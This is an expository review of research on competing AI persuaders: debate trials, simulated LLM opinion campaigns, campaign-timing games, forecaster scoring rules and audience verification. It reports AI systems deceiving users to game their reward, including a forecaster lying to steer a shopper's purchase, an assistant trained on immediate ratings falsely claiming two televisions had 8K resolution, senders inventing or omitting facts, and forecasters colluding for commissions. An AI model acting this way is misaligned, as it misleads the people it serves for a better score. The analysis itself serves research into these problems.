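In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 and climate change were true, after talking either to two AI advisers on opposite sides or to only one. Those who heard both sides were more accurate, by up to about 10 percentage points. People with mainstream views benefited more than sceptics. This is some of the best support for the view that competition informs an audience, although the experiment covered only questions that evidence can settle.

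### A trial that could test cancellation

None of these trials measured how political opinions respond when two AI systems tuned to change minds try to persuade the same people in opposite directions. A suitable trial would assign people at random to four groups: no persuasion, A's system only, B's system only, or both. Half of the last group would use A's system first, and the other half B's. If the effects add up, the shift in the last group should equal the sum of the shifts in the two one-sided groups.

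Such a trial would need about 1,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point departure from simple addition, if individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points.

The researchers would also need to test what participants know about the issue. If competition informs people, those who hear both sides should answer more questions correctly than those who hear one. To test whether competition rewards whatever the measure counts, the researchers could repeat the trial with untuned systems and see whether people come away with fewer false beliefs. They could also let each system read its rival's messages before replying, since a system is unlikely to expose a falsehood it never sees.

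## What simulated populations show about competing campaigns

Nobody has yet run that four-group trial on people, but researchers have run close equivalents on simulated populations, where they can show the same audience one campaign, both or neither.

### Red against blue

In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) had one language model (red) spread a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, while another (blue) rebutted it. The models' audience was a network of 50 simulated people, each with an opinion scored from −1 to 1. Anyone below −0.5 counted as a blue supporter and anyone above 0.5 as a red one. Blue started with 20 supporters and red with 10, and the other 20 were neutral.

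A third model, the judge, gave each message a potency score based on its clarity, evidence, relevance and impact. More potent messages used more of blue's 100-unit budget. Red had no such limit, but its most potent messages carried a penalty, because informed people tend to reject blatant misinformation. After each round, both sides saw how many followers they had gained or lost.

The simulated people also influenced one another under a bounded-confidence rule. Qasmi and colleagues tried three cut-off distances between neighbours' opinions over 100 rounds.

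| Distance | Blue's support | Red's support | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 20% | – |
| 0.3 | 40% | 25% | about 40% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 35% | about 70% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% | about 80% |

At the two larger distances, both sides gained supporters and few people stayed neutral.

Qasmi and colleagues then tested an early surge, multiplying the potency of blue's messages by 1.2 for the first 20 rounds. Blue's support peaked at 52%, compared with 50% without the surge, a difference of one person in a network of 50. They concluded that a surge wins people over quickly but risks exhausting the budget and losing influence later. But they stopped these runs after 50 rounds because the surge used up blue's budget so quickly, and the experiment therefore doesn't show the later loss.

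The apparent winner can depend on the rule for stopping the simulation. *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (Nasim, Gilani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar simulator that ends a run as soon as either side has a majority. Under that rule, blue's 52% would count as a decisive victory, even if blue had no resources left and red was about to recover.

Two other features make the 2025 results hard to interpret. The potency scores were unreliable. When two judge models scored the same messages, their agreement ranged from 0.085 to 0.625, depending on the experiment, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rule for how neighbours influence each other also seems to have the wrong sign. As printed, it is

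O_m ← O_m + μ·(O_m − O_n)

where O_m and O_n are two neighbours' opinions and μ is both the maximum distance and the size of the step. Suppose they are at 0.4 and 0.2, and μ is 0.9. The first person moves to 0.58, away from her neighbour, and becomes a red supporter without hearing from red at all. The usual rule would move her to 0.22.

This may be a misprint, since Nasim and colleagues describe people's opinions moving closer together in their simulator. But if the code follows the printed rule, the population would polarise even without campaigns, and would polarise more at larger distances, as in the table. Qasmi and colleagues don't report a run without campaigns, which would have helped to settle the question.

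### When to spend a campaign budget

Researchers had studied the choice between spending early and holding money back before anyone used language models for it. *A Two Phase Investment Game for Competitive Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues, 2018) extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model to a campaign with two phases. A person's opinion at the end of the first phase becomes her starting opinion for the second, and it makes her more receptive to later messages from the side she already leans towards.

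For one person who starts neutral, has no neighbours and hears from one campaign, a simple version of the model is

opinion after phase 1 = x_1/2

final opinion = w·(opinion after phase 1) + (1 + w·(opinion after phase 1))·x_2/2

Here x_1 and x_2 are the amounts the campaign spends on her in the first and second phases, and w is the weight she gives to the opinion she brings into the second phase. Suppose a charity has 4 units to spend, and her opinion measures how much she will donate.

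| Weight on earlier opinion (w) | Best early spending | Donation with the best split | All spent late | All spent early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.89 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

If a person gives little weight to her earlier opinion, a charity trying to persuade her wastes any money it spends early. If she gives it a lot of weight, the charity should spend nearly half its budget early, because early spending makes the later messages work better. Dhamal and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation on a network of 15,233 physicists.

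Dhamal and colleagues also simulated two rival camps with equal budgets on a network of 34 karate-club members. When members gave a high weight to their earlier opinions, both camps spent everything on the same central member in the first phase. At lower weights, the camps chose their plans at random, as in the Colonel Blotto example. The researchers can't guarantee that this game has a pure equilibrium, but they show that it always has a mixed one under mild assumptions.

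A camp's best timing depends on its rival's only when one message changes the effect of another. *Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* (Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues, 2018) analyses the case where a message works equally well whatever the listener already thinks. In the one-person example, a unit of spending would then always be worth w/2 early and 1/2 late, so each camp could choose its schedule without knowing the other's.

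### A population that reads and writes

These models represent opinions as numbers, so they can't capture how people respond to a message's content. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) instead uses 30 language-model agents, each with its own persona and a written opinion. Every agent follows four others. In each round, it reads their opinions and any campaign messages it has received, then rewrites its own opinion. Its starting opinion keeps some weight throughout, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

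One campaign model, the proponent, is instructed to argue for a claim, and another, the challenger, to argue against it. Each can send 250 messages over 25 rounds, or about eight per agent, and chooses the recipients at random. Eight rounds without campaigning follow. A separate model converts each written opinion to a number from −1 (rejects the claim) to 1 (accepts it), without affecting the simulation.

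Nasim and Fay ran simulations for eight claims, each with no campaign, with each campaign alone and with both. They did 992 runs in total, including the tests of timing and network structure. They compared every run that had a campaign with a campaign-free run that used the same network, personas and starting opinions.

### Opinions that move without a campaign

Average opinion moved even when nobody campaigned. This *baseline drift* ranged from −0.15 for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism to +0.15 for the claim that vaccination has reduced childhood mortality. The starting opinions were the same for every claim, so they can't explain the difference. The agents drifted towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. They moved least on contested claims, drifting slightly towards rejection.

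On the MMR claim, drift accounted for about two-fifths of the change in average opinion when both campaigns were active. A researcher who compared only opinions before and after the campaigns would have attributed the whole change to them.

The populations also lost 29–45% of their variance in opinion without any campaign. For example, if half of a population starts at −0.6 and the other half at 0.6, losing 40% of the variance would move the two halves to about −0.46 and 0.46. This loss was almost unrelated to how far the average opinion drifted.

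Campaigns further reduced the variance of the agents' opinions on all eight claims. On the claim that social media is a main cause of teenagers' mental-health problems, each campaign alone moved the average opinion by about 0.05 in its own direction, and when both ran, their effects cancelled almost exactly. This fits the view that opposing efforts cancel, but only for the average, because opinions still ended up less varied than they would have been without the campaigns.

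Nasim and Fay also tested a network with two communities whose opinions started 0.89 apart. The communities moved closer together without a campaign. Campaigns mostly narrowed the remaining gap and had little effect on the variety of opinion within each community. Qasmi and colleagues used the same measure of polarisation but found large increases. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how the simulated audience works, and neither result is good evidence about whether campaigns polarise people.

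### Campaigners that argue the other side

The campaign models didn't always argue for the side they were given. Nasim and Fay call sticking to the assigned side *side fidelity*, and they checked it by having another model classify every message without being told which campaign had sent it. The default stance in the table below is the population model's own position on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Default stance | What the campaign models argued |
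|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccination causes autism | Clearly false | −0.99 | 97% of the proponent's messages said the claim was false |
| 5G networks harm health | Clearly false | −0.85 | The proponent supported the claim in 7% of messages and hedged in 55% |
| Approved GM foods pose distinctive health risks | Mostly false | −0.75 | Both mostly argued their assigned sides |
| Remote work reduces productivity | Contested | −0.37 | Both mostly argued their assigned sides |
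| Social media is a main cause of teenagers' mental-health problems | Contested | −0.16 | Both mostly argued their assigned sides |
| Economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions | Contested | −0.05 | Both mostly argued their assigned sides |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity | Well supported | +0.20 | The challenger supported the claim in 22% of messages |
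| Vaccination has greatly reduced childhood mortality | Well supported | +0.89 | The challenger supported the claim in 58% of messages |

On the MMR claim, the proponent typically opened with "I will not argue that MMR causes autism" and then debunked the idea, so both campaigns argued against the claim. On childhood mortality, the challenger working alone raised acceptance by 0.21, largely because most of its messages supported the claim it was meant to attack.

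This check is needed because some of the campaigns switched sides, which makes the results weaker evidence that the truth wins than they appear to be. No campaign made the population more accepting of false claims than it would have been otherwise, while every campaign made it more accepting of well-supported claims, including the campaign assigned to argue against them.

GM food is a better test, because the evidence is fairly clear and both models argued their sides in at least 76% of messages. The proponent had some effect in the first few rounds, but it was gone by the end of the quiet rounds, while the challenger's effect lasted. According to the paper's main text, no effect moved back towards zero in the quiet rounds, but according to its appendix, the proponent's gains on GM food and 5G both did. The better-supported side therefore seems to have an advantage in this population. But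 the agents all run on one language model that already rejects the claim, so they may be returning to what the model learned in training rather than judging the arguments they have just read.

### Early, sustained or late

To study timing, Nasim and Fay used the claim about economic growth and emissions, which had the least baseline drift. Each campaign sent its 250 messages early (rounds 1–9), late (rounds 17–25) or evenly over all 25 rounds. An early or late campaign reached about 28 of the 30 agents in each active round, compared with 10 for one that sent its messages evenly.

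The next table shows how far the proponent moved average opinion towards the claim, compared with the matching run without campaigns. The proponent wants a high number, and the challenger wants a low one. Nasim and Fay state three of the figures directly, and 0.09 follows from the average difference they report between matching and non-matching schedules.

| | Challenger early | Challenger late |
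|---|---|---|
| Proponent early | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Proponent late | about +0.09 | +0.03 |

No pair of schedules is stable:

1. If both campaign early, the proponent can switch to late and raise its result from 0.06 to about 0.09.
2. The challenger can then switch to late and cut this to 0.03.
3. The proponent can return to early, which raises it to 0.15.
4. The challenger can follow, which brings it back to 0.06, where they started.

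The proponent does better when the two schedules differ, and the challenger does better when they match. Adding the sustained schedule doesn't create a stable pair of schedules, because it was never the proponent's best response. Against a sustained challenger, for example, the proponent gained 0.13 by campaigning late.

A mixed equilibrium still exists. If early and late were the only options and these figures were exact, the proponent would campaign early 40% of the time and the challenger 80% of the time, for an average result of about 0.08.

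These figures are imprecise, though, because each cell in the table averages only eight runs, with a margin of error between 0.03 and 0.10. The cycle also depends on the small gap between 0.06 and 0.09. If the proponent did at least as well by staying early when the challenger was early, neither side would want to switch, and early against early would be a pure equilibrium. When Nasim and Fay resampled their runs, 81% of the resamples had no pure equilibrium.

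The same cycle appeared on the two-community network and on the claim about childhood mortality. The childhood mortality result is weaker support than it seems, because the challenger often argued for the claim. All four combinations of early and late timing raised acceptance by more than 0.33, so the two campaigns were mostly helping each other. The result may show only that similar messages raise acceptance more when spread out than when they arrive together.

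### Why numerical agents play a different game

Nasim and Fay replayed the same deliveries on a numerical population with the same networks and starting opinions. Late against late was the only pure equilibrium in this population, and it appeared in every resample.

In the numerical model, one message moves a neutral agent by 0.1 towards the sender, whatever else the agent has heard. Each round also pulls the agent's opinion 30% of the way back to where it started. If a neutral agent hears the proponent in round 9 and the challenger in round 25, then, ignoring neighbours, the proponent's 0.1 shift shrinks to 0.1 × 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.0003, by the end, and the agent finishes at about −0.1. Each side therefore benefits from speaking last. This fading can't be the whole reason both sides send their messages late, because doing so was still the equilibrium when Nasim and Fay removed the pull towards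 starting opinions.

The numerical model also treats the two sides identically. If they swap schedules, the result changes sign, and if they use the same schedule, it is zero. With only two schedules, such a game always has a pure equilibrium, because whichever schedule beats the other is best for both sides. The language-model population isn't symmetric, because the proponent did better than the opponent in every combination of schedules, even when both campaigned at the same time. The four-step cycle therefore requires a population that favours one side as well as messages that interact.

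Nasim and Fay suggest that the messages interact because agents keep reinterpreting what they read. An agent that receives both arguments in the same round can weigh them against each other. If the challenger's message arrives much later, the agent may already have worked the proponent's argument into its own opinion and passed it on to its followers. This would explain why the challenger does better when it matches the proponent's schedule.

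The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. In Dhamal and colleagues' two-phase model, numerical agents can also produce mixed equilibria if their existing opinions affect how they respond to later messages. Replaying the same deliveries on these agents would show whether the cycle requires language or only that earlier messages change the effect of later ones.

### How far this applies to people

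The timing results are probably a poor guide to real campaigns. In the simulation, most effects lasted through the quiet rounds, but nobody knows how much real time eight rounds represent. Real people seem closer to the numerical population, where the effects of earlier messages fade and speaking last is therefore best.

The simulated audience also responds to false claims differently than people do. GPT-4o persuaded real people to believe conspiracy theories, but no campaign in Nasim and Fay's study produced a lasting increase in the simulated audience's acceptance of a false claim. A campaign tested only on simulated agents could therefore look safer than it would be with people.

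The agents probably also converge too easily. They have different personas, but one model writes all their opinions, just as one model played every persona in El and Zou's audience. Each agent also reads every campaign message it receives, whereas most people ignore most of theirs. Real populations can stay divided for decades, so a simulated population that loses a third of its variance in opinion in 33 rounds is unlikely to predict how divided people will be after a campaign.

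With a population of 30, researchers can detect only fairly large effects, and larger populations may behave differently. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to group size. Researchers therefore need to test larger groups before applying a result from 30 agents to a city.

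Unlike real persuaders, the simulated campaigns didn't choose whom to contact or change their plans when a rival acted. The cycle of best responses therefore comes from comparing separate runs, not from two systems reacting to each other. Nasim and Fay also haven't compared any of the results with human judgements. They checked the model that scores opinions against a second model on 320 opinions and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.93), but both models could make the same errors.

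A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could show real people the campaign messages that Nasim and Fay saved, either together or several days apart, and check whether their opinions change in the same order as the agents' did.

### Earlier findings that need rechecking

Baseline drift could change the red-against-blue results considerably. Without matching runs that had no campaigns, nobody can tell how much the messages contributed to either side's gains or to the rise in polarisation. The extra two points from blue's early surge need the same comparison, as well as longer runs to show what happens after the budget runs out.

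Keeping to the assigned side matters most for the red agent, which had to promote claims such as a flat Earth. Qasmi and colleagues don't report checking whether it did. If it sometimes debunked the claim instead, the judge could have given the message a high score, since the scoring criteria include evidence and whether the message addresses the misinformation. The simulation would then have counted a good rebuttal as powerful misinformation. The small models they used may have been more likely to argue for false claims than the newer model in Nasim and Fay's study, but confirming this would require checking the messages.

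Baseline drift is less of a problem for El and Zou's results because each simulated reader chose once between two messages instead of revising an opinion over many rounds. Side fidelity could still affect their election task, since a model might write a weak statement for a candidate whose positions it tends to avoid defending.

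## Whether a different measure or rule changes the outcome

If competition pushes persuaders towards whatever their owners measure, changing the measure should change how they behave. Researchers have tried scoring advisers on accuracy, paying creators more for serving neglected viewers, letting the audience check claims, and withholding rewards until the outcome is known. Each change removes the incentive for some kinds of misleading but not for others.

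### Scoring forecasters against each other

If people act on a forecast, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can raise its score by steering them towards an outcome that is easy to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) discusses an example by Othman and Sandholm, retold here with watch cases. A shopper asks an AI forecaster how likely she is to be happy with each of two cases, and buys the one with the better forecast. The true chances are 50% for case 1 and 25% for case 2. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores are negative and higher is better.

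If the forecaster is honest, she buys case 1, and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it falsely claims that case 1 has only a 20% chance of pleasing her, she buys case 2, and its honest forecast for case 2 scores −0.56 on average. Lying earns the higher score because the result of buying case 2 is more predictable, and she never discovers the lie because she never tries case 1. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

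Hudson's solution is to hire two forecasters, A and B, and give each one its own score minus the other's. For each case, the shopper believes whichever forecast is more favourable. The table shows A's expected score first, then B's. Both forecasters are honest about case 2.

| | B honest about case 1 | B says 20% for case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A honest about case 1 | 0, 0 | +0.22, −0.22 |
| A says 20% for case 1 | −0.22, +0.22 | 0, 0 |

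If both lie, she buys case 2 and their scores cancel out. Either could then gain 0.22 by telling the truth about case 1, because she would buy it and the other's false forecast would be scored. Honesty is therefore the best response whatever the other forecaster does. Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium and every forecast for that option is accurate. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

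Hudson also trained small models in an invented environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models that could gain by steering the decision became more accurate about the actions people took but less accurate about actions in general, and the user's benefit levelled off early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the user's benefit both kept rising.

### Unequal knowledge and outside payments

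The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true chances. Suppose B wrongly believes that case 2 has only a 5% chance of pleasing the shopper. If A claims the chance is 51%, she buys case 2. A then scores −0.70 and B scores −0.79, which puts A 0.08 ahead, whereas honesty would have given it no lead. A gains by recommending the worse case because B's forecast for that case is furthest from the truth.

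In Hudson's simulations, forecasters that made slightly different predictions didn't become dishonest. But the differences came from randomly switching off parts of the same model. Two companies' models might differ in more lasting ways, and one could learn where the other is usually wrong.

Two colluding forecasters can't both raise their scores, since the scores always add up to zero, but they can collude without lowering them. If both say 20% for case 1, each still scores zero. If the maker of case 2 pays each of them a commission worth more than 0.22 points, neither gains by breaking the agreement. The maker could also pay only A, who would claim 51% for case 2 and lose 0.14 points to an honest B. Any commission worth more than that makes the lie profitable. The rule therefore suits forecasters with no stake in the decision, which excludes a shop's own model.

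### Paying creators more to serve neglected viewers

A platform has more control over its creators' rewards than a shopper has over a forecaster's. Rewarding creators for user satisfaction instead of views helps, as described earlier, but they may still concentrate on the most popular tastes. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, assume that creators can't calculate a best response, so each one tries a small random change to its content and keeps the change if its reward doesn't fall.

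In one example, five viewers' tastes are points on a map. One is in the middle and the others are one unit to the north, south, east and west. A clip is worth 2 minus its distance from the viewer's taste. The only equilibrium, which is also the best result for viewers, has five creators serving one viewer each. But in the simulation, two creators stayed with the middle viewer, two served one outer viewer each, and the fifth hovered between the remaining two. The two in the middle didn't move because a small step away would have lost them more reward than it gained. When the platform halved the reward for pleasing the middle viewer, two creators moved out to serve the neglected viewers.

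On a real platform, the neglected viewers are harder to identify, so Yao and colleagues update each group's weight repeatedly:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−α × the group's average satisfaction)

Suppose α = 0.5, one group's satisfaction is 0.9 and another's is 0.3. After one update, pleasing the second group earns creators 1.35 times as much as pleasing the first. If both satisfaction levels stay the same, the ratio reaches about 4.5 after five updates. The rule requires only measurements of satisfaction, so it can work even if creators' strategies never settle. But the proof that it raises total satisfaction covers only a simplified case with many creators and completely separate tastes.

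Researchers tested a related method for three weeks on a large short-video platform. The experimental and control groups each had 3% of the platform's creators and 3% of its users, and users saw clips only from creators in their own group. The platform relaxed its matching standard for new clips when the viewers belonged to neglected groups, instead of changing payments. Likes per view rose by 1.13%, and the average number of topics each person watched rose by 0.71%.

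These results are promising, but they don't show that creators changed what they made, because the new matching rule by itself changes which clips people see. Activity among popular creators was 0.2% lower than in the control group in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third, so the response may still have been growing. The measure can also reward clickbait, because if a clip expressing outrage gets likes from a neglected group, the extra weight benefits its creator more than before.

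### Letting the audience check claims

Checking a claim tests the message rather than the audience's reaction to it. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play a game based on job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver can check. Each claim reduces the sender's payoff, and a check that shows a claim is false reduces it further. The receiver can make only a few checks, each of which reduces its own payoff, and then estimates all the facts.

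To see what checking does, they had Grok 4.1 Fast send messages to GPT-5 mini under three sets of rules.

| Rule | What the sender did | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, and claims are free | Invented and exaggerated much more | Lowest |
| Limited checks at a cost | Mixed true claims, false claims and omissions | Middle |
| Receiver sees the true value of anything disclosed | Rarely invented facts, but left out unfavourable ones | Highest |

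Checking therefore helped the receiver, but it also replaced lies with omissions. The comparison covers one pair of models, and results in the wider tournament depended heavily on the opponent. Mahmud and colleagues describe sender skill and receiver skill as largely inverse, but GPT-4.1 mini came last in both roles, and the rank correlation between the two across all five models is about 0.1.

The game has only one sender. A second sender could help if it knew the same facts and wanted the opposite decision, like the defence lawyer in the courtroom example. It could mention the gearbox, and it could tell the receiver which claims to check. Suppose the first sender makes 12 checkable claims, two of them false, and the receiver can check four. If she chooses at random, she catches at least one false claim 58% of the time. If the second sender truthfully points out the two false claims, she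 catches both. But the second sender could also accuse the first of lying about everything, which would leave her no better off than choosing at random.

A second sender could also make lying safer. If it sells a different car and adds 12 claims of its own, the receiver's four checks have to cover 24 claims, and the chance that she checks any particular one falls from a third to a sixth. The penalty must then be more than five times the gain from an undetected lie, instead of more than twice, to make lying unprofitable. If both cars have bad gearboxes, neither seller might mention the problem. *Verification Required* leaves games with more than two players, including collusion between them, for future work.

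### Waiting for the outcome

Some false claims are hard to check before a purchase but obvious afterward. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a shopping assistant. Simulated customers rated the assistant either at the end of the conversation or after seeing a simulation of what happened when they followed its advice.

A customer's true benefit was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product that didn't meet her requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by what she paid. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied at the end of the conversation, but their true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on ratings that customers gave after seeing the outcome raised both satisfaction and true benefit.

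The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant promised, but it can mislead if the outcome leaves something out. Suppose two suitable products cost £10 and £20. A customer who buys the expensive one gets a benefit of 0.5 instead of 1, but if she never learns about the cheaper one, her rating won't reflect the difference. Liang and colleagues also report better results in a study with real people, but they trained the assistants on ratings from simulated customers, with no competing assistant.

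Live platforms provide some evidence about later outcomes, though mostly about whether people come back:

- *Podcasts.* *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system that aimed to increase listening over 60 days and used early signals to avoid waiting that long. It recommended new shows that kept their listeners more often.
- *Pinterest.* *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. A system that predicted which items people would return to raised clicks on revisited items by 0.95% to 1.42%.
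- *Video.* In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a platform used viewers' questionnaire answers in training and tested the result on 5.1% of its traffic. Retention, reported satisfaction and watch time all increased.

These tests suggest that a platform can reward slower signals without losing immediate activity. They don't compare what people thought a month later. Someone can return every day to an app she wishes she used less, and a company can raise retention by sending more reminders or making it harder to cancel.

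Later outcomes are also hard to learn from. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that return visits are rare, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation. Some shallow signals reversed direction as predictors once the researchers accounted for how many items people had seen, while saving items remained a positive predictor.

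Competition would add to this difficulty. If a shop waits a month to ask a customer about her watch case, a rival can tell her in the meantime that she overpaid. Her answer would then depend on the rival's persuasion as well as the shop's honesty.

### What one company can change alone

A better measure may not spread if the first company to adopt it loses customers. Suppose two shops, A and B, can score their models either on purchases or on how satisfied customers are a month later. Scoring on purchases leads to exaggerated pitches, which take customers from an honest rival but make people buy less overall if both shops use them. The table gives invented profits in thousands of pounds, with A's first.

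| | B scores satisfaction | B scores purchases |
|---|---|---|
| A scores satisfaction | 60, 60 | 35, 70 |
| A scores purchases | 70, 35 | 45, 45 |

A earns £10,000 more by scoring purchases, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each ends up with £45,000, although both could have had £60,000. Neither will switch alone, so they need an enforceable agreement or rule.

Now suppose that exaggeration also costs a shop £15,000 in returns and complaints. Scoring purchases then earns A £55,000 instead of £70,000 if B scores satisfaction, and £30,000 instead of £45,000 if B scores purchases. Scoring satisfaction now earns more in both cases, so each shop will do it whatever the other does. Any cost above £10,000 has this effect. A fine could replace the cost of returns, but it would have to apply to both shops. If it applied only to A, A would switch and earn £35,000 while B earned £70,000.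 The problem is harder to solve in election campaigns because misled voters can't take back their votes.

The other proposals differ in how much cooperation they need from rivals. A company that hires forecasters can score them against each other without anyone else's agreement. A platform can reweight its own creators' rewards, though popular creators might move to a platform that pays more for mass appeal. A careful buyer can protect herself by checking claims, but she does little to deter a seller who sends everyone the same pitch. If one buyer in ten checks claims, and each checks a third of them, the penalty for a lie has to be 29 times the gain from it to deter the seller.

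*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence on what platforms might lose. In the experiment, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The extension kept the platforms' normal rankings for some participants and gave the others one of five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news.

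On average, the alternatives reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. They narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so the companies had not simply overlooked a better product.

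Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier rankings needn't conflict with the platforms' business. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one platform changed alone, because each participant in a treatment group had the new ranking on all three platforms at once. Some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook. The experiment also doesn't show how creators would respond, since almost all of their audience still had the normal feeds. A follow-up could change only one platform's ranking for some participants and all three for others. If the platform lost more time when it changed alone, its owner would have a reason to wait for its rivals to change.
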